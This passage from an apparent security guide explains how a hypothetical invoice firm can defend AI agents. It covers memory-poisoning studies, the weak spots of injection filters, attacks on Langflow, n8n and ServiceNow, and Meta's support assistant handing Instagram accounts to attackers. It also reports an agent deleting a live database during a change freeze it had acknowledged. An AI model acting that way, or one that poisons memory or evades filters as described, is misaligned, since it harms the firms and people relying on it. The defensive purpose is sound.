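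The study covered only one model. In the email, web and chat cases, the researchers also gave the agent the material in a block labelled as untrusted outside data, so an agent that collects its own email might do better or worse.

### Whether a full memory protects the agent

An agent that has worked for a year has many genuine notes in its memory, so it may be less likely to use a false one than a new agent whose memory is empty. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*. Their agent answered questions about hospital records, and all its users shared one memory. The attacker was an ordinary user who tried to make the agent confuse one patient with another.

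When the agent's memory started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers then started the agent with six legitimate memories, two of them about the targeted patient. The success rate fell to about 7% on GPT-4o-mini and to zero on Llama. Llama still accepted nearly all the poisoned entries, but its answers followed the legitimate examples.

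Doubling the poisoned queries from two to four made little difference, but letting the agent consult ten memories at a time instead of three raised the attack's success rate to 38% and 27%, because entries that matched the question less well also reached the model. The experiment used only one pair of patients and two small models that were already old by 2026, so the exact percentages may not apply to current systems.

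Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, got a much worse result with a well-stocked memory. The experiment used LongMemEval, a standard test of how well an assistant recalls long conversations, and added false statements to the memory, such as the wrong number of playlists in a user's music account. These statements contained no instructions and made up only 1.2% of the memory, but accuracy fell from 85% to 30%.

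The difference probably lies in which memories the agent retrieved. The hospital agent chose memories whose wording was closest to the question. Each poisoned entry had to mention a second patient, which made it a poorer match. Karunanidhi's false statements resembled the questions the agent would later face, so they could outrank genuine memories. Thousands of genuine notes about other suppliers would do little to protect the invoice firm from a false note about the supplier whose invoice has just arrived.

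The studies also differ in what access the attacker has. In earlier research, the attacker could often write directly to the memory store, which Torres and colleagues criticise as unrealistic for an outsider.

| Study | What the attacker can do | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Torres and colleagues | Send emails, with no access to the agent or its memory | How often the agent saved the material and how often it later had an effect |
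| Dash and colleagues | Plant text in things the agent reads, with no access to its memory | The same two steps, separately |
| Sunil and colleagues | Use the agent as an ordinary user who shares its memory with others | How often the agent answered about the wrong patient |
| Karunanidhi | Get false statements into memory through an untrusted source | How many questions the agent still answered correctly |

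Karunanidhi assumed that the false statements would reach memory and measured the damage afterwards. The fall to 30% therefore shows roughly what a firm might face after someone has filled the agent's memory with well-targeted falsehoods, not the chance that a fraudulent email will succeed.

The invoice firm may have people in all these positions. A stranger can only send it an email. A supplier who chats with its customer-service agent is an ordinary user, and could affect payments if that agent shares a memory with the invoice agent. The firm can prevent this by giving the two agents separate memories. A clerk who can edit the memory store has direct access.

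### What filters miss

Firms often put a filter in front of an agent to catch prompt injection. Dash and colleagues tested four of these filters on their poisoned material. PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as a guard, did best, catching 68% of the poisoned inputs and wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. CommandSans caught 52% and wrongly flagged 45%. At those rates, 400 harmless invoices a day would produce 4 false alarms with PromptArmor and 180 with CommandSans.

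PromptArmor caught 84% of the material with recognisable signs of an attack, such as an instruction to save something, but only 42.5% of the material that looked like ordinary facts or past experience. Its overall detection rate fell to about 62% after it was adapted to memory poisoning.

Plain falsehoods are even harder to catch. The filter in the memory system Karunanidhi tested caught 83% of instructions hidden in outside content but rejected none of the 360 false statements. A false account number looks like a true one, so a filter would need the right number already to tell them apart. Karunanidhi's company makes the system, which makes this unfavorable result somewhat more credible.

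Filters used alone have also failed when testers adapted their attacks to them, but they are still worth having as an easy first check. Trent recommends removing invisible characters before a message reaches the model, which does almost no harm to invoices. A few of those characters have proper uses in some languages, so the firm should keep the original message for staff to consult. Trent also suggests sending messages with known injections to a test mailbox and confirming that the agent does not act on them.

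### Restricting who can write

The firm can do more by limiting what outsiders can change. For the supplier database, ordinary access control is enough to let the agent look up records but not edit them, and to let only the staff who maintain supplier records change them. Reference guides, such as the firm's policy on late-payment charges, need named editors, and changes to them need the same second approval as changes to a prompt. Otherwise, anyone in the company could redirect the agent by editing a guide it relies on.

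Memory needs a different kind of rule because the agent writes it. Many agents have only a vague instruction to save whatever seems important, and a false notice about payment rules can easily seem important. Dash and colleagues recommend precise limits on what an agent may save as the simplest first defence. The invoice firm could allow a few kinds of note in a fixed form:

- whether a supplier bills in one part or several
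- the language to use when writing to the supplier
- the usual day of the month on which its invoices arrive

The agent would have no field for saving a bank account, an exception to the matching rules or a statement that a source is trustworthy. It would also lose some useful details, such as a long explanation of a supplier's unusual discounts, which staff would have to put in a reference guide.

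The agent should also keep separate notes on each supplier, so that an email from one supplier can change only what the agent remembers about that supplier. The orchestrator should use a verified sender address or supplier number to choose which notes to open, since anyone can type a familiar name into an email's display name.

Some agents save procedures as well as facts. Hermes can turn a completed task into a reusable set of steps, and in Dash and colleagues' tests it saved a planted step in 58% of attempts. It then takes each error-free run as evidence that the procedure works, so a harmful step can become more established with use. The invoice firm should turn this feature off or treat every new procedure as a change to the workflow definition, which a second person must approve.

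A model is less dependable than a fixed rule for judging which memories to trust. Sunil and colleagues built a defence that gave each proposed memory a trust score and stored only those with high scores. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, which left the agent with no memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151. Of those 82, 54 were poisoned, and every one had a perfect score.

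Torres and colleagues had more success with a defence that combines a policy on what to save with an optional check of each memory when the agent retrieves it. The policy has three levels of strictness. They report that the defence sharply reduced successful attacks, with little loss of usefulness on their own set of office tasks. A firm could measure that loss for itself by replaying past invoices under each level and counting how many the agent can no longer handle.

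### Recording where each fact came from

A provenance record for a note in the agent's memory should include the sender, the source document, the date and the task in which the agent saved the note. If the firm discovers that an email was fraudulent, it can then find every note that came from that email. Without such a record, staff have to read the whole memory and guess which notes came from the email.

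Some systems also use provenance to decide which memories the agent sees. Karunanidhi's system gives each memory points for its similarity to the question and more points if it came from a trusted source. With the default settings, a trusted source could offset a similarity gap of at most 0.175. The false statements had gained 0.32 by resembling the questions, so they still scored higher, and the defence made no detectable difference.

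Karunanidhi then gave provenance more weight. Memories from outside sources now lost 0.245 points, while similarity could add at most 0.45. To outrank a trusted memory, an outside one therefore needed a similarity score about 0.54 higher (0.245 ÷ 0.45), and few had one. In a test where most outside content was harmless, accuracy rose from 32% to 70%. But when the correct answers themselves came from outside sources, accuracy dropped to 4%. For all 120 questions, the ranking had removed every memory that contained the evidence.

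The invoice firm is partly in this second situation. A supplier's email is an outside source, but it is the only source for the invoice number and the amount billed, so an agent that ignores everything from outside can't do its job. The firm should decide which source to believe for each kind of fact. The email can supply the amount billed, the order system the amount agreed, and only the supplier database the bank account.

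As another remedy, Karunanidhi proposes limiting how many of the memories an agent consults can come from outside. If the agent consults ten at a time, for example, no more than three might be outside memories. Karunanidhi has not built this version, so nobody knows yet how well it works.

An agent's own summary can also disguise an untrusted source, according to work by Louck that Karunanidhi cites. If the invoice agent saves a summary of a week's emails and the orchestrator labels it "written by the agent", a stranger's claim in those emails looks like the firm's own knowledge. The orchestrator, not the model, should instead give the summary the label of its least trusted source.

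### Separating reading from acting

Accurate labels don't stop a model from following an instruction it reads. A safer design prevents text from outsiders from choosing the agent's next action, whether or not anyone recognises it as an attack. CaMeL is one such design. As Karunanidhi summarises it, CaMeL separates the order of steps in a task from the data those steps use, and attaches permissions to each piece of data. The invoice firm could apply the idea like this:

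1. A planning model receives the firm's request to check an invoice and propose a payment. It does not see the email. It writes a short program that extracts the invoice details, looks up the supplier and the order, compares the amounts and, if they match, proposes a payment.
2. A second model reads the email. It has no tools, and can only fill in a supplier number, an order number and an amount.
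3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its source. The amount has the label "email" and the bank account has the label "supplier database".
4. Before each use of a tool, the software checks these labels against fixed rules. It accepts an amount from an email only if it matches the order, and never accepts a bank account from an email.

If the email contains hidden text like that in the October campaign, the instruction to forward the message reaches only the second model. That model cannot forward anything, and the program has no forwarding step. The attacker may still get the second model to fill in a wrong amount, but the comparison with the order will expose it.

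The main drawback is inflexibility, because the planning model has to choose the steps before anyone has read the invoice. For example, a supplier might write that a bill replaces one sent last week. If the program has no step for cancelling the earlier bill, it must stop and pass the case to a clerk. If this happened with 5% of invoices, staff would receive 20 extra cases a day and, at ten minutes each, spend more than three hours on them. The firm can estimate its own rate by running a month of old invoices through the design and counting how many stop.

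Running two models also costs more than running one, and engineers have to write and maintain the rules. The invoice firm can avoid some of this expense because its process is nearly the same every time. Its engineers can write the program once, as part of the workflow definition, and do without the planning model. A customer-service agent would lose more flexibility, since customers ask for many different things and the right next step often depends on what they write.

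This design doesn't protect against false information. If someone has altered the supplier's bank details, the program follows the correct steps, the label correctly identifies the supplier database as the source, and the money goes to the wrong account. Karunanidhi similarly notes that controls of this type limit what untrusted data can cause but don't stop an agent from treating it as true.

### Letting memories expire

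A false note does more damage the longer the agent can read it. The firm can give each note an end date, after which the orchestrator stops showing it to the agent. Otherwise, a false note about a supplier could affect payments for years. If the supplier sends two average invoices a week, a 90-day limit would keep the number of affected payments to about 26, worth €65,000.

A note's expiry date has to be fixed when the agent saves it. If each use renews the note, a false note about a supplier the firm deals with often will never expire. A person can renew the few notes worth keeping after checking them against their source. Some correct notes will also expire, so the agent may again query a two-part bill that it had learned to expect, which will take a clerk a few minutes to resolve.

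Gradually reducing trust in older memories is a weaker version of the same defence. Sunil and colleagues included it in their system, but in their simulated retrieval it would not have removed any of the 54 poisoned entries, because all of them started with a perfect score. Expiry also does little against a note that causes harm on the first day. It limits how long a mistake can keep causing harm, so the 90 days should be shorter for anything that affects money directly.

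### Checking critical facts against a master record

Some facts are too important to take from an email, a summary or the agent's memory. The firm should keep these facts in a master record that no agent can change, and have conventional software consult it every time. For invoices, they are each supplier's bank account, the value of each order, and who may approve an exception.

Payment software can take a supplier's bank account number from the master record without passing it through the model. The agent's payment request then names only the supplier. The agent cannot enter a false number from an email or memory note, because the tool has no field for it. Sunil and colleagues recommend a similar safeguard for their hospital agent, checking any claim that one patient's records have moved to another's against a database that users cannot alter.

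Fraudsters will then try to change the master record itself, usually by requesting a change. Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* relays a warning from Australia's cyber agency that criminals often target small businesses because these firms rely on trust and email for account changes instead of checking independently. When a supplier writes that it has changed banks, the agent should do no more than open a request for staff. An employee should then call the supplier on a number the firm already had, and a second employee should approve the change.

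If six suppliers change banks in a month and each check takes 20 minutes, the checks take two hours in total. One fraudulent change that gets through could cost far more than that staff time in its first week. The call may annoy suppliers and delay an invoice by a day or two, but it is one of the few checks that work equally well against a forged email, a poisoned memory and a dishonest employee acting alone.

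The master record should keep every earlier value, with the name of the person who changed it and the evidence for the change. The firm should store that history where the people who edit supplier records cannot alter it. Otherwise, someone with an editor's login could change an account number, wait for the next payment and put the old number back.

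## Securing the orchestration server and its stored credentials

The orchestration server holds credentials for the mailbox, the order system and the bank, and these systems act on what it sends them. An intruder who controls the server can therefore send those systems instructions directly, without forging an invoice or tampering with a supplier's record.

### What an intruder gains

The stored credentials are the quickest thing for an intruder to take. Orchestrators commonly encrypt them but must decrypt a credential each time they use it, so the decryption key is usually on the same server. An intruder who copies both can use the credentials from another machine, even after the firm repairs the flaw that allowed the break-in.

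The intruder can also edit workflow definitions, for instance by deleting the step that checks an invoice against its order, or adding one that forwards suppliers' correspondence to an outside address. Changing the passwords afterwards would not undo these edits, so the agents would keep following the altered workflow.

These actions look like the firm's own. The bank's fraud checks may flag an unfamiliar payee, but the login looks normal. If all the agents share one account, the firm's own logs are not much more help, since they show only that "automation" made the payment.

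### Attacks on Langflow and n8n

On 17 March 2026, a GitHub advisory described a flaw, CVE-2026-33017, in the agent-building tool Langflow. The flaw let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run code on it without logging in. The cloud-security company Sysdig set up decoy servers within hours. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) records the first attack 19 hours and 59 minutes after the advisory, although nobody had yet published working attack code. The earliest attackers only tested whether the attack worked. Between 24 and 30 hours after the advisory, another attacker copied a decoy server's settings, which in a typical installation include database logins and cloud keys.

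In *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity of VulnCheck count 12 Langflow flaws that attackers have used, 11 of which they first saw in use in 2026. VulnCheck recorded more than 15,000 successful attempts on its decoys. One attacker stole credentials. Another mined cryptocurrency and switched off the server's audit log, so investigators had no record of part of the intrusion. The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit Critical Langflow and Rails Flaws in Credential-Probing and C2 Activity* (2026) reports a further wave, beginning on 30 August, in which attackers looked for keys to AI and cloud services and for Langflow's own secret key.

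At least one attack hit a production system rather than a decoy. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent exploits Langflow in first fully autonomous ransomware attack* (2026) describes an intrusion in which a language model broke into an exposed Langflow server, collected credentials, and encrypted and wiped a company's production database. Sysdig, which investigated the attack, found that the database was on a separate server and that the Langflow machine was only the entry point.

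n8n is a workflow automation platform that many firms use to connect their databases, cloud services and internal systems. Its flaw, CVE-2025-68613, let any user who could edit workflows run code on the server. n8n released a fix in December 2025. From mid-January, decoys belonging to the internet-security company Akamai recorded attempts to use the flaw, which Lefton (2026), in *Zerobot Malware Targets n8n Automation Platform*, traces to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines under one operator's control. The operator was trying to add n8n servers to the network.

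On 11 March 2026, CISA added the n8n flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and gave federal agencies two weeks to fix it. Shadowserver, which scans the internet for vulnerable machines, counted 24,607 n8n servers still unpatched on 5 February, according to SC Media's *CISA adds n8n RCE flaw to list of known exploited vulnerabilities*. Intel 471 counted all the n8n servers it could see on the internet on 16 March, including patched ones, and found 71,537.

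### The ServiceNow flaw

Large companies use ServiceNow, a commercial platform, to run IT support and other internal processes, increasingly with AI agents. *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents* (Knowles, 2026) describes a flaw, CVE-2025-12420, that let an attacker who knew only an employee's email address impersonate that employee in a conversation with the platform's agents.

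Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found the flaw and, posing as an administrator, used it to have an agent create a new account with full administrative rights. The agent asked for confirmation before each step, but the impersonator could give that too. A confirmation step therefore protects a firm only if the answer has to come through a channel that the person making the request doesn't control.

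AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow, calls this the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found up to then. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* found no evidence of abuse at the time of disclosure, and a January 2026 CISA assessment in GCVE, a public vulnerability database, lists exploitation as "none".

| Software | What the flaws allowed | What attackers did |
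|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Running code on the server, in the March case without a login | Copied credentials and mined cryptocurrency; in one case went on to wipe a company's database |
| n8n | Running code on the server with the login of anyone who could edit workflows | Tried to install botnet malware |
| ServiceNow | Acting as any user and directing agents with that user's rights | Nothing known at disclosure |

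### Whether anyone has rewritten a business workflow

None of these accounts describes an intruder rewriting a company's business process. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, lists workflow modification as a possible result of the n8n flaw, but Lefton reports only attempts to install malware.

The clearest case of tampering with workflows comes from software development. The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026) reports a finding by the security company Socket that more than 500 GitHub accounts had added credential-stealing workflows since 7 October. GitHub Actions automates tasks such as building and testing programs, so these workflows did not handle payments, but they show that attackers will alter stored automation on a large scale to get credentials.

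CERT-In, India's cyber-response agency, has warned of attacks closer to the invoice firm's situation. According to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026), attackers abused trusted business workflows to trigger unauthorized payments. But someone can abuse a workflow without taking over the software that runs it, for instance by submitting a false request.

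The lack of a confirmed case is weak reassurance, because much of the evidence comes from decoys, which have no real suppliers and no money to redirect, and a company that lost money this way might not publish the details. The invoice firm should treat credential theft from orchestrators as an established danger, and workflow tampering as a plausible one that takes little effort to check for.

The danger extends to other products. *Critical Orkes Conductor Vulnerability Exploited in Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports attacks in September on another orchestrator, through a flaw that attackers could exploit without logging in. *Critical Node-RED Flaw Exploited in Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in November attackers used a flaw in the automation tool Node-RED to try to install a bot and programs for remote control. So a firm that moves from Langflow to a rival product still has to secure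 the server.

### When the breach is at a supplier

In August 2025, attackers got into the systems of hundreds of companies without breaking into the companies' servers. The companies used Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software firm Salesloft, and many had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. Each connection used an OAuth token, a credential that lets one service act in another without a password.

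The attackers stole these tokens from Drift. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers used them to export large amounts of data from Salesforce instances from 8 to 18 August, at the latest count. The attackers then searched the data for more credentials, such as cloud keys and passwords typed into support cases. They did not need a flaw in Salesforce itself. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025).

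Salesloft at first indicated that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were safe. But on 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts. They advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

A customer could have lost its records even if it had patched all its own machines. But it controlled what each token could reach and whether staff stored passwords in support cases. Larsen and colleagues also note that the attackers deleted traces of their queries but left the logs intact, so customers could still find out from the logs what the attackers had taken.

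### Finding the servers and taking them off the internet

The invoice firm can't protect an orchestrator it doesn't know about. Sysdig warns that firms often deploy tools like Langflow and n8n outside the usual security review, with broad access to other systems. An analyst there might have set up n8n on a spare machine without IT's approval, using a personal mailbox login to chase late deliveries, and nobody would be patching it.

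Several records can reveal such a server:

- bills from cloud companies and AI vendors, including those on staff expense claims
- the list of outside applications that employees have authorised to use the firm's email, files and customer records
- a scan of the firm's own network and internet addresses
- the answers when someone simply asks each department what it has automated, with a promise that nobody will get into trouble

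For each orchestrator, the firm should record its owner, its version, the credentials it holds and who can edit its workflows. The list should include agents that nobody uses. Costello found that an active ServiceNow agent could be run even if it had never been offered to staff through a chat channel. AppOmni suggests reviewing agents unused for more than 90 days.

The next job is to make the server unreachable from the open internet. Staff can connect through a virtual private network (VPN) or a gateway that requires a login before passing anything on. An outsider scanning for vulnerable servers then finds the gateway but cannot test the orchestrator. The gateway can also have flaws, so it needs prompt patching too.

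Some orchestrators have to receive messages from outside, such as a notice from a bank that a payment has failed. The firm can keep the editing screen private and put a small relay program on the internet to accept only those notices. The invoice agent doesn't need a relay, because the orchestrator can collect email from the mailbox.

Outgoing connections need limits as well. The orchestrator has only a few legitimate destinations, such as the mailbox, the order system and the model vendor, and a firewall can block the rest. In the attacks on Sysdig's decoys, the intruders sent stolen data to unfamiliar servers and tried to download more tools from them. Such a firewall would have stopped those connections. An intruder might still send data out through a permitted service such as email, so the firewall protects less if the server can send mail to anyone.

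### Patching by exposure

Organisations take a median of about 20 days to install a patch, according to Sysdig. A publicly reachable Langflow server patched on that schedule would have been open to an attack already in use for roughly 19 of those days.

Waiting for official confirmation doesn't help much. SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list* reports that CISA listed the March Langflow flaw on 25 March. That was a week after the first attack. CISA listed the n8n flaw about eight weeks after Akamai's decoys first recorded attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers Exploit Critical Langflow Bug in Just 20 Hours* cites research by the security company Rapid7 in which the median time from a flaw's publication to its listing fell from 8.5 days to 5 over a year. Five days is still far longer than the 20 hours attackers needed to exploit the Langflow flaw.

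The firm should rank its servers in advance by who can reach them. Hive Pro's *Automation Gone Rogue* recommends starting with n8n servers that are accessible from the internet or shared by several customers. Security fixes skip the usual cooldown, but an orchestrator behind the VPN can usually wait until an engineer has tested the fix. If an exposed server has no fix yet, someone should have the authority to disconnect it the same day without calling a meeting.

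A first patch may also be incomplete. n8n's *Security Advisory* describes further ways to exploit the December weakness, which the company closed only in later versions. A firm that installed only the December release would have remained vulnerable. In September, Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys* advised users to install Langflow's newest release but to treat the fix as unverified, because the developer had not confirmed that it closed the latest flaw. It also advised anyone who had run an exposed server to assume that attackers had got in and to replace every key.

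### Separating editing from running

The n8n flaw required a login with permission to edit workflows, so the password of anyone with that permission could open the whole server. Suppose 15 people at the invoice firm have such logins, mainly because it was the default, and only 3 ever change a workflow. Removing the permission from the other 12 cuts the number of passwords an attacker could use this way by 80%. The 12 can still see how an invoice is progressing and restart one that has stalled. n8n recommends limiting editing to fully trusted users, though NVD cautions that this is only a short-term substitute for the patch.

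Even the three editors don't need to work on the live server, because they can edit a test copy that holds fake credentials and past invoices. Once a second person has approved a change, a release program copies it to the live server, where no employee's everyday login can edit anything. For emergencies, the firm can keep one editing account, with its password in a sealed envelope or the electronic equivalent, and set up an alert to two managers whenever someone uses the account.

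The live server should then run only definitions that went through this process. An intruder who can edit a workflow on the server can probably replace a checksum stored beside it. A digital signature is harder to fake because the release program signs each approved definition with a private key that never leaves its own machine. The live server has only the matching public key, which can verify a signature but can't create one.

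The signature has to cover the prompts, the tool list and any outside file the definition refers to, or an intruder can change those without invalidating the signature.

An intruder with full control of the server can also switch off the signature check, so the regular comparison of running and approved versions should happen on a separate machine, more than once a day. If the firm's 400 daily invoices arrive evenly over eight hours, at most about 50 of them, worth €125,000, will go through an altered workflow before an hourly comparison raises the alarm. With a daily comparison, all 400 could go through.

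Integrity checks are good at catching a quiet edit by an insider or a moderately careful attacker, but they don't reduce what the server can do. A skilled intruder might send the machine running the checks a clean copy of a workflow while the server runs something else. An attacker can also misuse a credential directly, without altering any workflow.

### Keeping credentials in a vault

A vault is a program on a separate machine that stores credentials and supplies them to authenticated programs. When the invoice agent needs to look up an order, the orchestrator requests a credential for the order system from the vault, uses it and discards it. The vault records the request. This removes the need to store passwords in the orchestrator's settings, where the Langflow attackers looked for them.

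The vault also makes a stolen credential quicker to replace. An engineer can change the bank credential in a single place, whereas without a vault they may have to search through scripts and settings on several machines to find every copy.

An intruder on the orchestrator can still request credentials from the vault, because the vault is set up to accept the orchestrator's requests. The vault can limit the damage by refusing unusual requests, such as 300 in a minute or one at 3 a.m. for a system that the agents use only in the daytime. But the firm should keep the most dangerous credentials off the orchestrator. A small payment service on its own machine can hold the bank credential, so that someone who copies everything on the orchestrator does not get it. The orchestrator sends the service a proposed payment, and the service applies its own limits before contacting the bank.

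### What one stolen credential reaches

Least privilege means giving each agent or account only the access its task requires. At first, the invoice firm instead has its invoice, customer-service and reminder agents share one account, called "automation". Its engineers created the account when they built the system, gave it wide permissions so that nothing would break, and have not changed its password since.

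The firm has 900 suppliers. After the change, each agent has its own identity and receives a credential that lasts 15 minutes. The payment service holds the bank credential.

| | Stolen "automation" credential | Stolen invoice-agent credential | Control of the whole server, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts mailbox | Read, send and delete all mail | Read the invoice folder | Read the invoice folder; send reminders from a fixed template |
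| Supplier records | Read and change all 900, including bank accounts | Look up 30, without bank accounts | Look up more over time, without bank accounts; no changes |
| Order system | Read, create and approve orders | Read open orders | Read open orders |
| Customer records | Read and change all | None | Look up customers one at a time |
| Bank | Pay any account | None; can propose a payment to a known supplier | None; can propose payments to known suppliers |
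| How long it works | Until someone changes the password | 15 minutes at most | Until the firm removes the intruder |

The limit of 30 lookups is based on the workload. At 50 invoices an hour, the agent handles 12 or 13 in 15 minutes, so 30 leaves room for busy periods. Someone who stole the credential could read at most 3.3% of the supplier records before it expired.

The last column is worse than the middle one because an intruder who stays on the server can request a new credential every 15 minutes for each of the three agents, and so has all the access the agents have between them. That is still much less access than before. The intruder can't change a supplier's bank account or pay a stranger, though false proposals could lead the firm to overpay real suppliers, one of whom might be working with the intruder. Running the customer-service agent on a different machine would reduce the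 intruder's access further.

How much a short credential lifetime helps depends on how the program renews its access. OAuth tokens often come in pairs, with a short-lived access token and a longer-lived refresh token used to obtain new access tokens. The Drift attackers stole both kinds. The firm should protect whatever renews a credential at least as carefully as the credential itself. It should also have each connected system reject requests that don't come from the firm's own servers, so that a stolen token doesn't work from the attacker's machine.

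Separate identities also help in an investigation. If the log shows the reminder agent reading supplier records, something is wrong, because that agent's work doesn't require them. Under the shared account, the same entry would look normal. The firm can also revoke one agent's access while the other two keep working. Each agent identity needs a named employee who is responsible for it, or it will remain in place after it is no longer needed.

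The permissions of an agent's tools matter as much as those of its account. The ServiceNow agent in Costello's demonstration could create a record in any table, including the one that determines who is an administrator. A tool that could only open support tickets would have been useless for that attack, no matter who was directing the agent. ServiceNow removed the agent after AppOmni's report.

Three agents and five systems make 15 sets of permissions to decide, and a first attempt will get some wrong. Engineers can log which permissions each agent uses for a month, remove the rest, and replay past invoices to see what fails. A month's log will miss tasks that occur only at year-end, so somebody who knows the accounts calendar should check the result. Where an older system offers only a full-access login, the firm can write a small program that holds the login and passes on only the few requests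 the firm allows. If the firm can do only part of this in the first month, it should begin with the bank and the supplier records.

### Running the server or renting it

A firm can run an orchestrator on its own machines or pay a vendor to host it. The best argument for a vendor is faster patching, as the ServiceNow case shows. AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and a week later ServiceNow had installed the fix for most of the customers it hosted. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, customers who ran the software themselves and some hosted customers with unusual configurations received an update to install. By contrast, Shadowserver still found 24,607 unpatched n8n servers about seven weeks after the n8n flaw became public. The products differ, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but many firms clearly patch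 more slowly than a competent vendor.

However, one breach at a vendor can affect many customers at once, as happened with Drift. In November 2026, the developer platforms WorkOS, Northflank and Trigger.dev all disclosed hacks (Arghire, 2026, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks*). The same month, the German hosting company Mittwald disclosed that attackers had compromised 56 customer projects through a server that let customers connect AI assistants to their accounts. The attackers went unnoticed for eight days (Martin, 2026, *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*).

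| | Firm runs the server | Vendor hosts it |
|---|---|---|
| Installing security fixes | The firm's job, including at weekends | The vendor's job, with occasional exceptions |
| Main exposure | The firm's own mistakes and delays | A breach at the vendor, which may affect all its customers |
| Evidence after an attack | Everything on the machine, if nobody erased it | Whatever logs the vendor supplies |
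| Choosing permissions and editors | The firm | The firm |
| Replacing stolen credentials | The firm, once it notices | Often the firm, once the vendor tells it |

Hosting suits the invoice firm if it has no engineer on call at night. It should still keep the payment service and the master record of bank accounts outside the vendor's platform, so that a breach there exposes invoices and orders but can't move money by itself. Before signing, the firm should ask how soon the vendor will report a breach, whether customers can download their own access logs, and how to revoke every connection at once. It should then practice revoking the connections at a quiet time, because otherwise it may discover during an attack that nobody knows how.

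## Setting payment limits and approvals that the model cannot change

Even on a well-protected server, an agent may request a bad payment because of an intruder, a false record or a faulty update. The firm's loss then depends on which limits still work when the agent has failed.

### Why a rule in the prompt is weak

The invoice firm could add a sentence to the agent's prompt telling it never to send more than €20,000 a day to new accounts. The agent would probably follow this rule on most days, but the model has to read the rule, work out whether it applies and keep count, and whatever corrupts the agent can corrupt any of those steps. Text hidden in an invoice may include a false exception to the rule. An intruder can delete the sentence. After an update, the model may not treat an old supplier's new bank account as a new account.

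The payment service that holds the bank credential can apply the same rule in ordinary code. It keeps a daily total of its payments to new accounts, which the text of an email cannot change, and refuses any payment that would take the total past €20,000.

An agent can also break a written rule when no attacker is involved. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on limiting what agents spend and do, cites an agent that deleted a live database in July 2025 during a freeze on changes. The agent had acknowledged the instruction to leave the live system alone, but no software enforced it.

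A firm that relies on its model's judgement instead of outside payment limits could lose that protection by changing models. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), three leading models each passed 79 of 80 payment tasks with no payment or budget errors. GPT-6 Astra passed all 26 tasks designed to cheat it, but GPT-6 Luna passed only two of them. Even Astra's perfect score doesn't rule out occasional failures, since a model that failed 1 such task in 10 would still have about a 6% chance of passing all 26 (0.9²⁶). When faced with nine requests to pay again for data they already owned, Claude Opus 5.5 refused every one and Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid every one.

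Most published tests don't help a firm judge the safeguards outside the model. *APort Vault* (2026), a study of attacks on payment agents, points out that nearly all published tests measure whether the model declines to request a bad transfer, and few measure whether software between the model and the payment tool would block it.

### The Instagram accounts lost through Meta's support assistant

In March 2026 Meta, Instagram's owner, gave its AI support assistant the power to reset passwords to help people who had lost access to their accounts, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026). Attackers asked the assistant to link a new email address to someone else's account. The assistant sent a code to that address, and they used it to reset the password.

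Krebs on Security (2026) reports that attackers posted pro-Iranian images when they defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force. Meta confirmed the White House hack but disputed that the attackers had used this method. Other attackers wanted short usernames, which collectors buy.

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) confirms the widely reported total of 20,225 people affected. It lists a breach date of 17 April and a discovery date of 31 May, 44 days later. The method may have been known before the breach, since Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites a report that Telegram users had discussed it since March.

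The figure of 20,225 accounts is a maximum. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the company counted accounts that had a password reset through the tool, had no two-factor authentication and had probably been accessed by an outsider. Some of those logins may have come from the real owners. However, *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, gives the number as "at least" 20,225.

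Early reports disagreed about whether two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to the owner's phone, had protected people. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reported that attackers were bypassing it. Analytics Insight's *Instagram Security Glitch Sparks Hacking Fears Despite Meta Fix* cites the researcher Jane Manchun Wong, who said that attackers had taken over a secondary account with two-factor authentication turned on.

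The stronger evidence suggests that it did help. Meta said in its letter that attackers could log in only where the owner had not enabled it, and the attackers who published the method also said that the method failed against protected accounts. Engadget later corrected its article to say that attackers had triggered password resets on protected accounts without getting into them. Some owners may have mistaken an unexpected reset for a takeover. Wong's case remains unexplained, and Meta's total can't help explain it because the company did not count protected accounts.

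Meta blames a bug in separate software that should have checked that the email address in the request matched the one on the account. Nobody had poisoned the assistant's data or seized a server. A working identity check, independent of the assistant, would have kept the attacker from receiving a code even if the assistant had been completely persuaded.

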